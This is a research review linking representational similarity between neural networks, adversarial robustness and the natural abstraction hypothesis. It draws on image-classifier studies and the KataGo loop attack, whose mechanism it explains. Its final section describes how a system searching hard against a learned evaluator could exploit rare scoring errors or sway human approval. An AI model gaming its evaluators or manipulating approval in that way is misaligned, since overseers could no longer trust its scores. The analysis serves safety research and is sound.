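Adversarial training made the networks slightly less alike by CKA on ordinary pictures, but much more alike by shared invariance. The two standard networks represented photographs very similarly but were much less similar in which image changes left their representations unaffected, as the sceptical view would predict.

To find the worst case, the search also pushed the second network's representation of the substitute as far as possible from its representation of the photograph. This succeeded for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks, so even two very similar robust networks can disagree completely about some inputs. This is consistent with their robustness to small changes, because the search didn't limit how much a substitute could differ from the photograph.

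Nanda and colleagues then compared three training methods that all use adversarial examples: standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar ordinary accuracy and similar robust accuracy, but their shared invariance was only about 0.5 in most comparisons. This is near the level for two standard networks and far below the 0.93 for two networks trained with the same adversarial method. Networks trained with standard adversarial training and TRADES were closer to each other than to those trained with MART.

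This result is the best evidence for separating the effect of robustness from the effect of the procedure that produces it. If robustness itself made networks alike, equally robust networks should be alike whichever method produced them. The result also limits the objection to image inversion, because images made with one robust network are not automatically interpretable by another.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared robust and standard networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. The CKA between the two kinds was very low. Adversarial training therefore seems to make networks less like standard ones, as well as more like one another. If standard networks converge as they grow, they may be converging on something quite different from what robust networks learn,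 so their convergence may not bring robustness.

Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each network's representations of ordinary pictures with its representations of attacked copies. In standard networks, the attack hardly changed the early layers' representations, but the CKA between the two sets fell to almost zero by the final layers. In robust networks, the two sets were nearly indistinguishable at every layer. Two robust networks that are alike on ordinary pictures should therefore stay alike on attacked ones, because the attack barely changes either network's representations. Standard networks that are alike on ordinary pictures may not stay alike on attacked ones.

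Cianfarani and colleagues found that networks trained against different but related kinds of attack, such as those with different norms, had similar representations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Nanda and colleagues, who varied the training objective instead of the attack and measured shared invariance instead of CKA. CKA may have missed differences that inversion would reveal.

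### Similar representations with different readouts

Klabunde and colleagues found that more robust ImageNet networks agreed less often in their answers on ordinary pictures, even if they represented those pictures more similarly. Comparing the full lists of predicted probabilities led to the same conclusion. On inverted pictures, agreement rose with robustness.

Some of the fall in agreement may reflect lower accuracy. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70% with no adversarial training to 53% at a limit of 3, while that of a much wider network fell from 78% to 70%. Less accurate networks give more wrong answers, which can differ between networks. The growing accuracy gap between these two also lowers their highest possible agreement from 92% to 83%. Klabunde and colleagues found that observed agreement was well below the maximum possible, so the lower maximum did not force the fall.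 However, agreement rose when they measured it relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They give this result little weight because the lowest possible value is unrealistic.

They next looked for the source of the disagreement among the most robust ImageNet networks. If the representations were the source, they should have been less similar for photographs on which two networks disagreed. By the three global measures, they were slightly more similar. The Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. The remaining possible source was therefore the readout.

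Klabunde and colleagues removed each network's readout, froze the rest, and trained a new readout on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Although the new readouts were less accurate than the originals, they agreed more often than the original readouts of either the robust or the standard networks, except in some comparisons involving ResNet-18. One likely reason is that training a linear readout on a fixed representation has essentially one best solution, so networks with nearly the same representation should end up with nearly the same readout.

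Using new readouts to make the networks' answers more alike also made the networks somewhat easier to fool, probably because the new readouts had learned only from ordinary photographs.

A related experiment shows how much robustness can change while a representation stays the same. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) uses model stitching to test whether one network can use another's representation. Stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a single simple layer, and trains only that layer.

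Robust and standard ResNet-18 networks could be joined in either order, at any depth, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when the first part came from a standard network and extended past the first few layers, the combined network lost all its robustness, even if the rest came from a robust network.

Balogh and Jelasity also stitched robust networks to themselves. They inserted the new layer into an otherwise unchanged network and trained only that layer, for ordinary accuracy. The network became more accurate but much less robust, mainly when the new layer was in the first half. Just before the new layer, the original and altered networks have identical representations of every possible input, attacked or not, so they would score perfectly on any similarity measure there. Even perfect similarity at one layer is therefore not enough to make two networks equally robust.

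The result was different near the output. A network remained robust when its early and middle layers came from a robust network and its last few came from a standard one. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that inputs have already formed separate clusters for each class by that stage, so the remaining task is easy. A representation can thus protect a network if attacks do not move inputs from one cluster to another, but comparing two networks on ordinary pictures does not show whether attacks can do this.

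### Making networks more like people

The studies so far mostly changed how networks were trained and then examined similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the representations first. They started from the observation that existing vision models place similar dog breeds near each other but often fail to capture broader relations. One standard network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, perhaps because they have similar colours and textures.

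Muttenthaler and colleagues used data from people who looked at three pictures and chose the odd one out. These judgements were too few to retrain large networks, so the researchers used them to adjust the representation of one large model, the teacher. They then used the teacher to judge many new sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained several other vision models to reproduce its judgements, including its uncertainty, while penalising large changes to those models' original parameters.

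On sets of pictures from broadly different categories, the models originally chose the same odd one out as most people in 36–57% of cases, which rose to 66–69% after further training. A single person agreed with the majority of the others in 62% of cases. The models' representations also became much more similar to one another, although the models had originally been trained in very different ways. This is a rare experiment in which researchers deliberately made networks converge.

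It also made them more robust to shifted and unusual data. One test used the BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test pictures of a class come from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. Another used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, and accuracy there rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Neither test involves someone searching for a change that will fool the model, so the gains don't show that the models became harder to attack.

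Even these gains may not come from similarity itself. The models learned from a large teacher, which may have passed on useful knowledge unrelated to human judgements. Comparing them with models trained in the same way from the unadjusted teacher would help separate the two effects.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also used ImageNet-A when they reported that human-like models resist natural adversarial examples. They compared existing models without changing any of them. The relation between human-likeness and robustness remained after they corrected for each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so differences in that accuracy do not explain it.

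They also offer a theoretical reason to expect similarity to people to make a model more robust. They measure similarity by the share of questions of the form "is this picture closer to that one or to the other?" on which a model and a person agree. They suggest that choosing an adversarial example amounts to choosing an object on which the model and the person disagree as much as possible. A model that agrees with people more often should then leave an attacker fewer such objects to choose from.

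But this measure is an average over a fixed set of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, there are about 499 million such questions, so a model that agreed with people on 99.9% of them would still disagree on about half a million. An attacker can also use altered copies of the pictures, which none of the questions cover.

### Copying a statistic of the brain

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, did test deliberate attacks after changing the representation. Their starting point was a recording by Stringer and colleagues of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at pictures. Stringer and colleagues measured how much the neurons' activity varied along each of its independent directions. With the directions in order of decreasing variance, the variance along the $n$-th was roughly

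$$\lambda_n \propto \frac{1}{n}$$

If the variance falls off too slowly, much of the activity lies in fine details, and a small change in the picture can change the representation abruptly. If it falls off too quickly, the representation can hold little detail. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that the brain's pattern balances detail and robustness.

Nassar and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, adding a penalty whenever the variances deviated from this pattern. They used no adversarial examples in training. In a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), the penalty made two common attacks clearly less successful.

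Results for deeper networks were mixed. In an ordinary network with three hidden layers, imposing the pattern on only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness, but imposing it on all three did. In a convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough. When Nassar and colleagues forced the second layer of the ordinary network to have equal variance in every direction, the network became easier to attack, and restoring the pattern in the last layer did not help.

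Networks were more robust with a different penalty, which directly discouraged large changes in the loss when the picture changed slightly. Their variances did not follow the brain's pattern, so the pattern is unnecessary for robustness. It may have helped only because it made the networks smoother.

The experiment also provides little evidence about similarity in the sense used for convergence. The pattern describes how much variance each direction has and does not restrict which inputs are near one another. If we shuffled a network's representations of 1,000 digits, so that each digit received the vector of another, the variances would not change, but the neighbour overlap with the original network would fall to chance. Nassar and colleagues made their networks resemble a mouse's brain in one summary statistic, which is much weaker than giving them the same representation.

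Both of their attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss. A defence can sometimes defeat such attacks by gradient masking, which makes the gradient uninformative even though small changes to the input can still fool the network. These results don't prove that gradient masking occurred, but tests with more varied attacks would have made them more convincing.

### An ensemble with readable attacks

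Gradient masking did turn out to explain a much stronger claim of robustness. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a classifier that adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. They reported a robust accuracy of about 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training, which would have exceeded the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard.

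The attacks on this classifier seemed to support the claim. Like the attack that turned an elephant into a dinosaur, they made changes that people could recognise, as the hopeful view predicts.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr tested the classifier again in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that the random noise and the method of combining answers hid the directions an attack needs to follow. After they adapted standard attacks to deal with both, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10.

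The attacks that changed images in recognisable ways were real, but the first tests had missed subtler ones, so the recognisable changes were not good evidence that the network had human-like concepts. The network also no longer counts as an example of one that became robust by representing images better, without training on attacks. It would have been the most impressive such example.

### The possible causes

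The possible causal relationships involve four variables: scale, training method, similarity and robustness. Developers choose the scale and training method, but they can change similarity and robustness only by changing something about the network or its training. Researchers testing whether similarity affects robustness must therefore show that the change they made did not affect robustness in some other way.

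| Arrow | Experimental support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale to similarity | Some; mostly comparisons of existing models | The trend depends on the measure and the models |
| Scale to robustness | Moderate; tests of models that differ mainly in size | The effect varies by task and is usually modest |
| Training method to robustness | Strong; adversarial training works on images and text | It works less well against new kinds of attack |
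| Training method to similarity | Strong for shared invariances, mixed for ordinary pictures | Results differ between datasets |
| Robustness to similarity | Weak | Equally robust networks can differ if their training methods differ |
| Similarity to robustness | None for deliberate attacks | Nobody has isolated it |

The evidence fits the view that the training method affects both similarity and robustness. If so, the correlation that Jones and colleagues found would exist even if neither affected the other. Robustness may still increase similarity somewhat, since a network that has to ignore small changes has fewer features to choose from. But the comparison of three training methods suggests that it still has many.

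To test the missing arrow from similarity to robustness, an experimenter could start with a varied group of standard networks and fine-tune copies of them in three ways, never using adversarial examples:

1. Train every network to match the same table of similarities between ordinary pictures, taken from one standard network.
2. Train each network equally hard to match a different table, taken from a different standard network, so that the group does not converge.
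3. Train every network to match one table taken from an adversarially trained network.

All three groups should end with the same accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The experimenter would then attack them with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for these networks, to avoid mistaking gradient masking for robustness.

If the first group became more robust than the second, similarity itself would be the likely cause, and this would be the first direct evidence for the hopeful view. If only the third group improved, what the networks converged on would matter more than the convergence itself. On the sceptical view, the first two groups would be equally robust. On the pessimistic view, each network in the first group would be as easy to fool as before, but an attack on one would work on the others more often.

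A version that takes less work is already possible, because Muttenthaler and colleagues have published their retrained models, which are more similar to one another than the originals were. Both sets of models could be attacked and compared. If robust accuracy stayed near zero in both, this would show that networks can become much more similar to one another and to human judgements while remaining just as easy to attack. If it rose after retraining, the comparison could not show whether the cause was similarity or the influence of the teacher.

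## What the gap says about natural abstractions under optimization

If networks agree about ordinary inputs but fail on inputs found by search, believers in natural abstractions have to decide whether the failures count against their hypothesis. This is hard to judge with photographs, because nobody can write down exactly what a dog looks like. The board game Go is a clearer case because its rules define the important concepts exactly, amateurs learn those concepts easily, and the best programs are much stronger than any human player.

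### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, and try to control more territory than their opponent. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) defines a group's liberties as the empty points directly next to it. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group, so a player who miscounts the liberties of a large group can lose the game.

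KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it explores before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule that prevented this, then trained another adversary.

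The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a loop around some of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
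| With the rule about passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the rule about passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without the rule | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without the rule | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Without the rule | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

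The adversary itself plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly in a game recorded on the project's *Human games* page. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

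Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a novice can beat the adversary, so it should not have won at all. People have since used loops to beat several more programs. The pessimistic view predicts that learners that converge will share weaknesses like this, although the experiments did not measure how similar the programs' representations are.

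### Two concepts of a liberty

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. Such a network could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a simplified version, let $a_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and suppose that no liberty touches two stones of the group. The total that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ is

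$$m_{i \to j} = a_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. Each stone then adds its own liberties to the totals it receives.

In a chain of 20 stones, the liberty totals stop growing once they have travelled from one end to the other, and the total at every stone is correct. A loop of 20 stones has no ends, so the totals keep going round. After 30 steps, the total at each stone includes almost every liberty three times. If the loop has only two liberties left, the total at most of its stones is six, so a group that is two moves from capture seems safe.

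Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. When he edited a position to break the loop but left the inner stones surrounded, KataGo judged it correctly. He also estimated that large, vulnerable loops occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so a more complicated method would rarely help the network in training.

Another commenter took the case as evidence against the attractor reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which learners move from any near-copy of a natural concept to the concept itself. Liberties are about as clear a concept as a learner could meet, yet KataGo seems to have settled on a near-copy that almost always gives the right answer in normal play. The commenter argued that it makes little sense to call a concept natural if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it.

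A further comment described the real concept as the number of different empty points next to the group, and the near-copy as a sum collected by moving from stone to stone without recording which stones have been visited. Programmers often make the same mistake, writing code that works on branching structures but fails on loops. Although the real concept is simpler to define, the near-copy is simpler to compute, so a bias toward simplicity may favour it.

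One commenter replied that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that training it to be more robust would probably bring it much closer. Another thought the attack itself was an example of natural abstraction, because the adversary had found a general pattern in KataGo's errors that people could understand well enough to use themselves.

### Whether robust training closes the gap

KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved networks. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies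 in Go*.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on loops | Visits per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 12 months | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 12 months | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a trend. But every attacker in the table won by capturing a loop of stones. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

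Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. They did this for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest attacker. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much compute as the defence. A separate new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute.

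All these attacks used loops, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. People find the differences subtle and the variants about equally easy to defend against, but each variant was largely a new problem for KataGo.

The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour and so might avoid the counting error that Wu described. Tseng and colleagues trained the first transformer to play Go at a professional level, and it lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played a transformer. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the rarity of loops could still be.

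These results count against the claim that KataGo needed only a small correction. If it had almost learned the natural concept, training on a few kinds of loop should have protected it against the others. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that robust training moves a network toward the concept. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack kept working as search increased.

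More training might also succeed where nine rounds failed. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so KataGo trained on only a small sample of the possible loops. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't cover later networks.

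A believer in natural abstractions could explain this evidence in three ways. Learners may not have reached the natural concept yet, their concepts may agree only under shared conditions, or the network may contain the concept but use it badly.

### A natural concept that learners have not reached

The Go results are consistent with the claim that the world has natural abstractions, because the real number of liberties determines when a group is captured, whatever KataGo computes. The results contradict the claim that learners arrive at the same summaries, but a defender can say that this claim applies only to more capable learners.

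A reply to the online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* says that each environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a system needs fairly general capabilities before it has to use nearly all of them. A narrower system may use only some. On this account, KataGo's failure is not very surprising, because it is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else.

Go raises two difficulties for the account. First, the same defender wrote that natural abstractions are far easier for an agent to use than the alternatives, but if Wu is right, the flawed way of counting was the easier one. Second, the set of abstractions is supposed to be discrete, but nine rounds of training produced a series of networks that each handled the latest loops and failed on slightly different ones. That looks more like a range of near-copies than a jump to the real concept.

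The evidence from images is more encouraging. Zack Davis argued in the 2024 post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial training may be able to make a network's categories match human ones. In one of his examples, attacks on an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits rarely succeeded until the changes reached an $L_2$ length of about 4. Changes that large visibly altered the digit, for example by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4.

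Davis's more striking example comes from Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained networks to withstand changes of length up to 10 in photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They then attacked the networks with changes of length up to 30, which is modest given that two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also tended to name the wrong animal, whereas random changes of the same length had no effect on them. People therefore shared some of the networks' remaining weaknesses.

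Critics of the post thought that adversarial training might make a network rely less on certain fragile features without giving it the right concept, so new kinds of attack would still work. The Go results fit this criticism well. Images may be different because a single limit on the size of changes allows a huge variety of them, whereas KataGo trained on a few families of loops.

Another critic doubted that a learnable correct boundary always exists. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be jagged at every scale. That may be true of plans, but it can't explain the failures in Go, where a simple rule gives the exact number of liberties.

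A third critic used Go to argue against the theory that fragile but predictive patterns cause adversarial examples. On that theory, the network is fine and the problem lies in the data or the test. The critic objected that the rules decide who wins in self-play, yet KataGo is still vulnerable. This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because a count that goes wrong only on large loops predicts the winner in almost every self-play game. Such a count is itself a pattern that is useful on ordinary inputs but fails under attack.

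If models just haven't learned the natural abstractions yet, larger and more general models should need fewer examples to learn each correction, and a correction for one variant should carry over to others. Howe and colleagues give a modest example of such carry-over: large language models kept more of their protection when the attack text moved. One person replying to Davis cited a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Another asked whether size was the cause, since developers had been deliberately trying to increase the use of shape.

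This response can excuse any failure, since a believer can always say that the next model will have the concept. It becomes testable only when someone says in advance how quickly the failures should disappear.

### Concepts that agree only under shared conditions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes convergence to the pressures and surroundings that learners share, some of which are common to everything that computes. Describing an apple exactly would take about $10^{25}$ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. Almost any learner should therefore come to treat an apple as an object. Other concepts depend on learners having similar senses, living at a similar scale or training on human language.

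Convergence can also depend on earlier accidents. Sharks and dolphins could evolve the same shape only because both have a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look quite different. If human-like concepts in networks also depend on such accidents, they could match people's concepts on ordinary inputs, and strong optimisation would find the inputs where they differ.

The essay's main example, the multi-resolution classifier, no longer provides much support because its apparent robustness later turned out to be gradient masking. Go is a better example, since programs that all learned by self-play share a flaw that people, who learn in other ways, do not have. Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods also fits the essay's argument.

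The transformer result complicates this, because the essay emphasises that a concept can depend on architecture, yet changing the architecture left the flaw in place. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that both of them misjudge. If so, the programs' common factor was the training pressure, and the hypothesis would predict that a program trained against a varied population of opponents would have different weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest such training as a possible defence.

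Several commenters on the essay questioned whether its hypothesis really differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One argued that the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that these are close to universal. If every capable learner faces them, the concepts that converge under them are natural in the sense most believers in natural abstractions care about. But if convergence also requires other shared pressures, the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting.

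Another commenter argued that natural concepts require a natural measure of similarity, whereas convergent concepts require only that learners happen to measure similarity alike. For example, colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue may not be close when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Someone replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory precisely to avoid having to choose a measure of similarity. In their example, points are drawn from two sources and then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible. The two sources are still the shortest explanation of the data, and a learner could recover them.

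*Abstractions are not Natural* argues more directly that different goals produce different concepts. In its example, two agents can change the colours of squares in a 6-by-6 grid. One gets points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other gets points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the centre. With limited memory, the first agent would find it useful to distinguish top from bottom, and the second to distinguish edge from centre.

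The defender's reply to the essay accepts that one of the clearest ways to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to find capable, general-purpose systems with different goals and pressures that fail to converge. The agents on the grid are too simple to count, because neither needs any general ability. Current networks are also a poor test, because most of them share much of their data and many of their training methods.

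If the convergent hypothesis is right, models trained under similar conditions will keep agreeing on ordinary inputs as they grow, but search will still find inputs where they depart from human concepts. Changing the training data or objective should change which inputs those are. If these failures disappeared as models grew, regardless of the training method, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

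### A sound concept with a faulty readout

Someone who believes in natural abstractions could also say that the network contains the right concept but its later layers misuse it. The best support for this is Klabunde and colleagues' finding that disagreement between robust networks came mainly from their readouts.

KataGo's internal activations provide a little evidence on this. Wang and colleagues compared them on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a loop in one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A network trained against the attack differed from the original in the same channels.

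This shows that something inside KataGo responds to loops, so later layers could in principle use it. But the wrong count is at least as likely to first appear in those channels. Robust training changed the internal representation there, which suggests the fault was not confined to the final readout.

A direct test would be to freeze KataGo's network and train only a new readout on positions with a few kinds of loop. If the readout also evaluated positions with other kinds of loop correctly, the network must already have represented the concept. In the same test on image models, new readouts should become steadily more robust as the models get larger, provided the readouts' training data includes adversarial images.

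The results for standard image networks make this response the least promising of the three. Cianfarani and colleagues found that, in the final layers, the representations of attacked images are almost unrelated to those of the originals. A better readout can't recover information that an attack has removed from the layer below it. The response is more plausible for networks whose representations are already robust, but it gives no reason to think that size alone made them robust.

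### From bounded attacks to open-ended search

Most of the evidence on images comes from bounded attacks, which make small changes to a real picture. Believers in natural abstractions often care about whether an AI system could safely pursue a learned concept as a goal, which is a more demanding test. Davis's post connects the two, arguing that a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe if a system uses it to search an enormous space for the highest-scoring action.

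The flawed count of liberties shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a program chose moves to maximize its own groups' liberties, as measured by the near-copy. Joining the two ends of a long chain would roughly triple the measured count without adding any real liberties. The program would therefore fill the board with loops, even though the count is nearly always right in good play, where loops are rare.

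The harder a system searches, the more its rare errors matter. Suppose a model wrongly gives the top score to one in every million bad plans. If one plan in a thousand is excellent, and every excellent plan also gets the top score, then 99.9% of top-scoring plans are excellent. If only one plan in a billion is excellent, the figure falls to 0.1%, even though the model's error rate has not changed.

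This is also why we can learn little about hard optimisation from the success of image generators, which are good at producing typical pictures. As noted in one discussion under Davis's post, asking for a sample with an extremely unlikely score amounts to optimising for that score, and the training data contain almost nothing to show what such a sample should look like.

Failure under bounded attacks is fairly good evidence of failure under open-ended search, because a search with more freedom can use the same errors, but it isn't proof. If real dogs score 0.99 and the best adversarial picture scores 0.95, an open-ended search for the highest score will still return a photograph of a real dog. The results for CLIP suggest that assuming real photographs score highest is often too optimistic, since noise-like images outscored them.

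A system that acts through a robot or a business may also be unable to reach the evaluator's errors, because it can't adjust every pixel the evaluator will see. This limit protects the evaluator less than one might hope. KataGo's adversary could only make legal moves and had to rely on KataGo to build most of the losing position, but it still won nearly every game. Go attacks fall between the two kinds of search, because they have no original input to stay close to but must obey the rules.

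It is much riskier to infer that a network is safe because it resists bounded attacks, since an open-ended search can move far from any test picture. Gaziv and colleagues' networks still behaved sensibly at three times the distance used in training, and Salvatore and colleagues found that, for some of a robust network's classes, images generated from noise looked like the right animals. Robustness therefore extends some way beyond the training limit, but nobody knows how far.

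The training method also depends on staying close to real examples. A slightly altered photograph of a dog can keep the label "dog", but someone would have to judge an arbitrary image or plan. Critics of Davis's post noted that asking people about enough such cases would be slow and expensive. People's answers about these cases may also be unreliable. Gaziv and colleagues could change what people saw with fairly small edits to photographs, and a system searching for human approval might find similar ways to change what people approve of.
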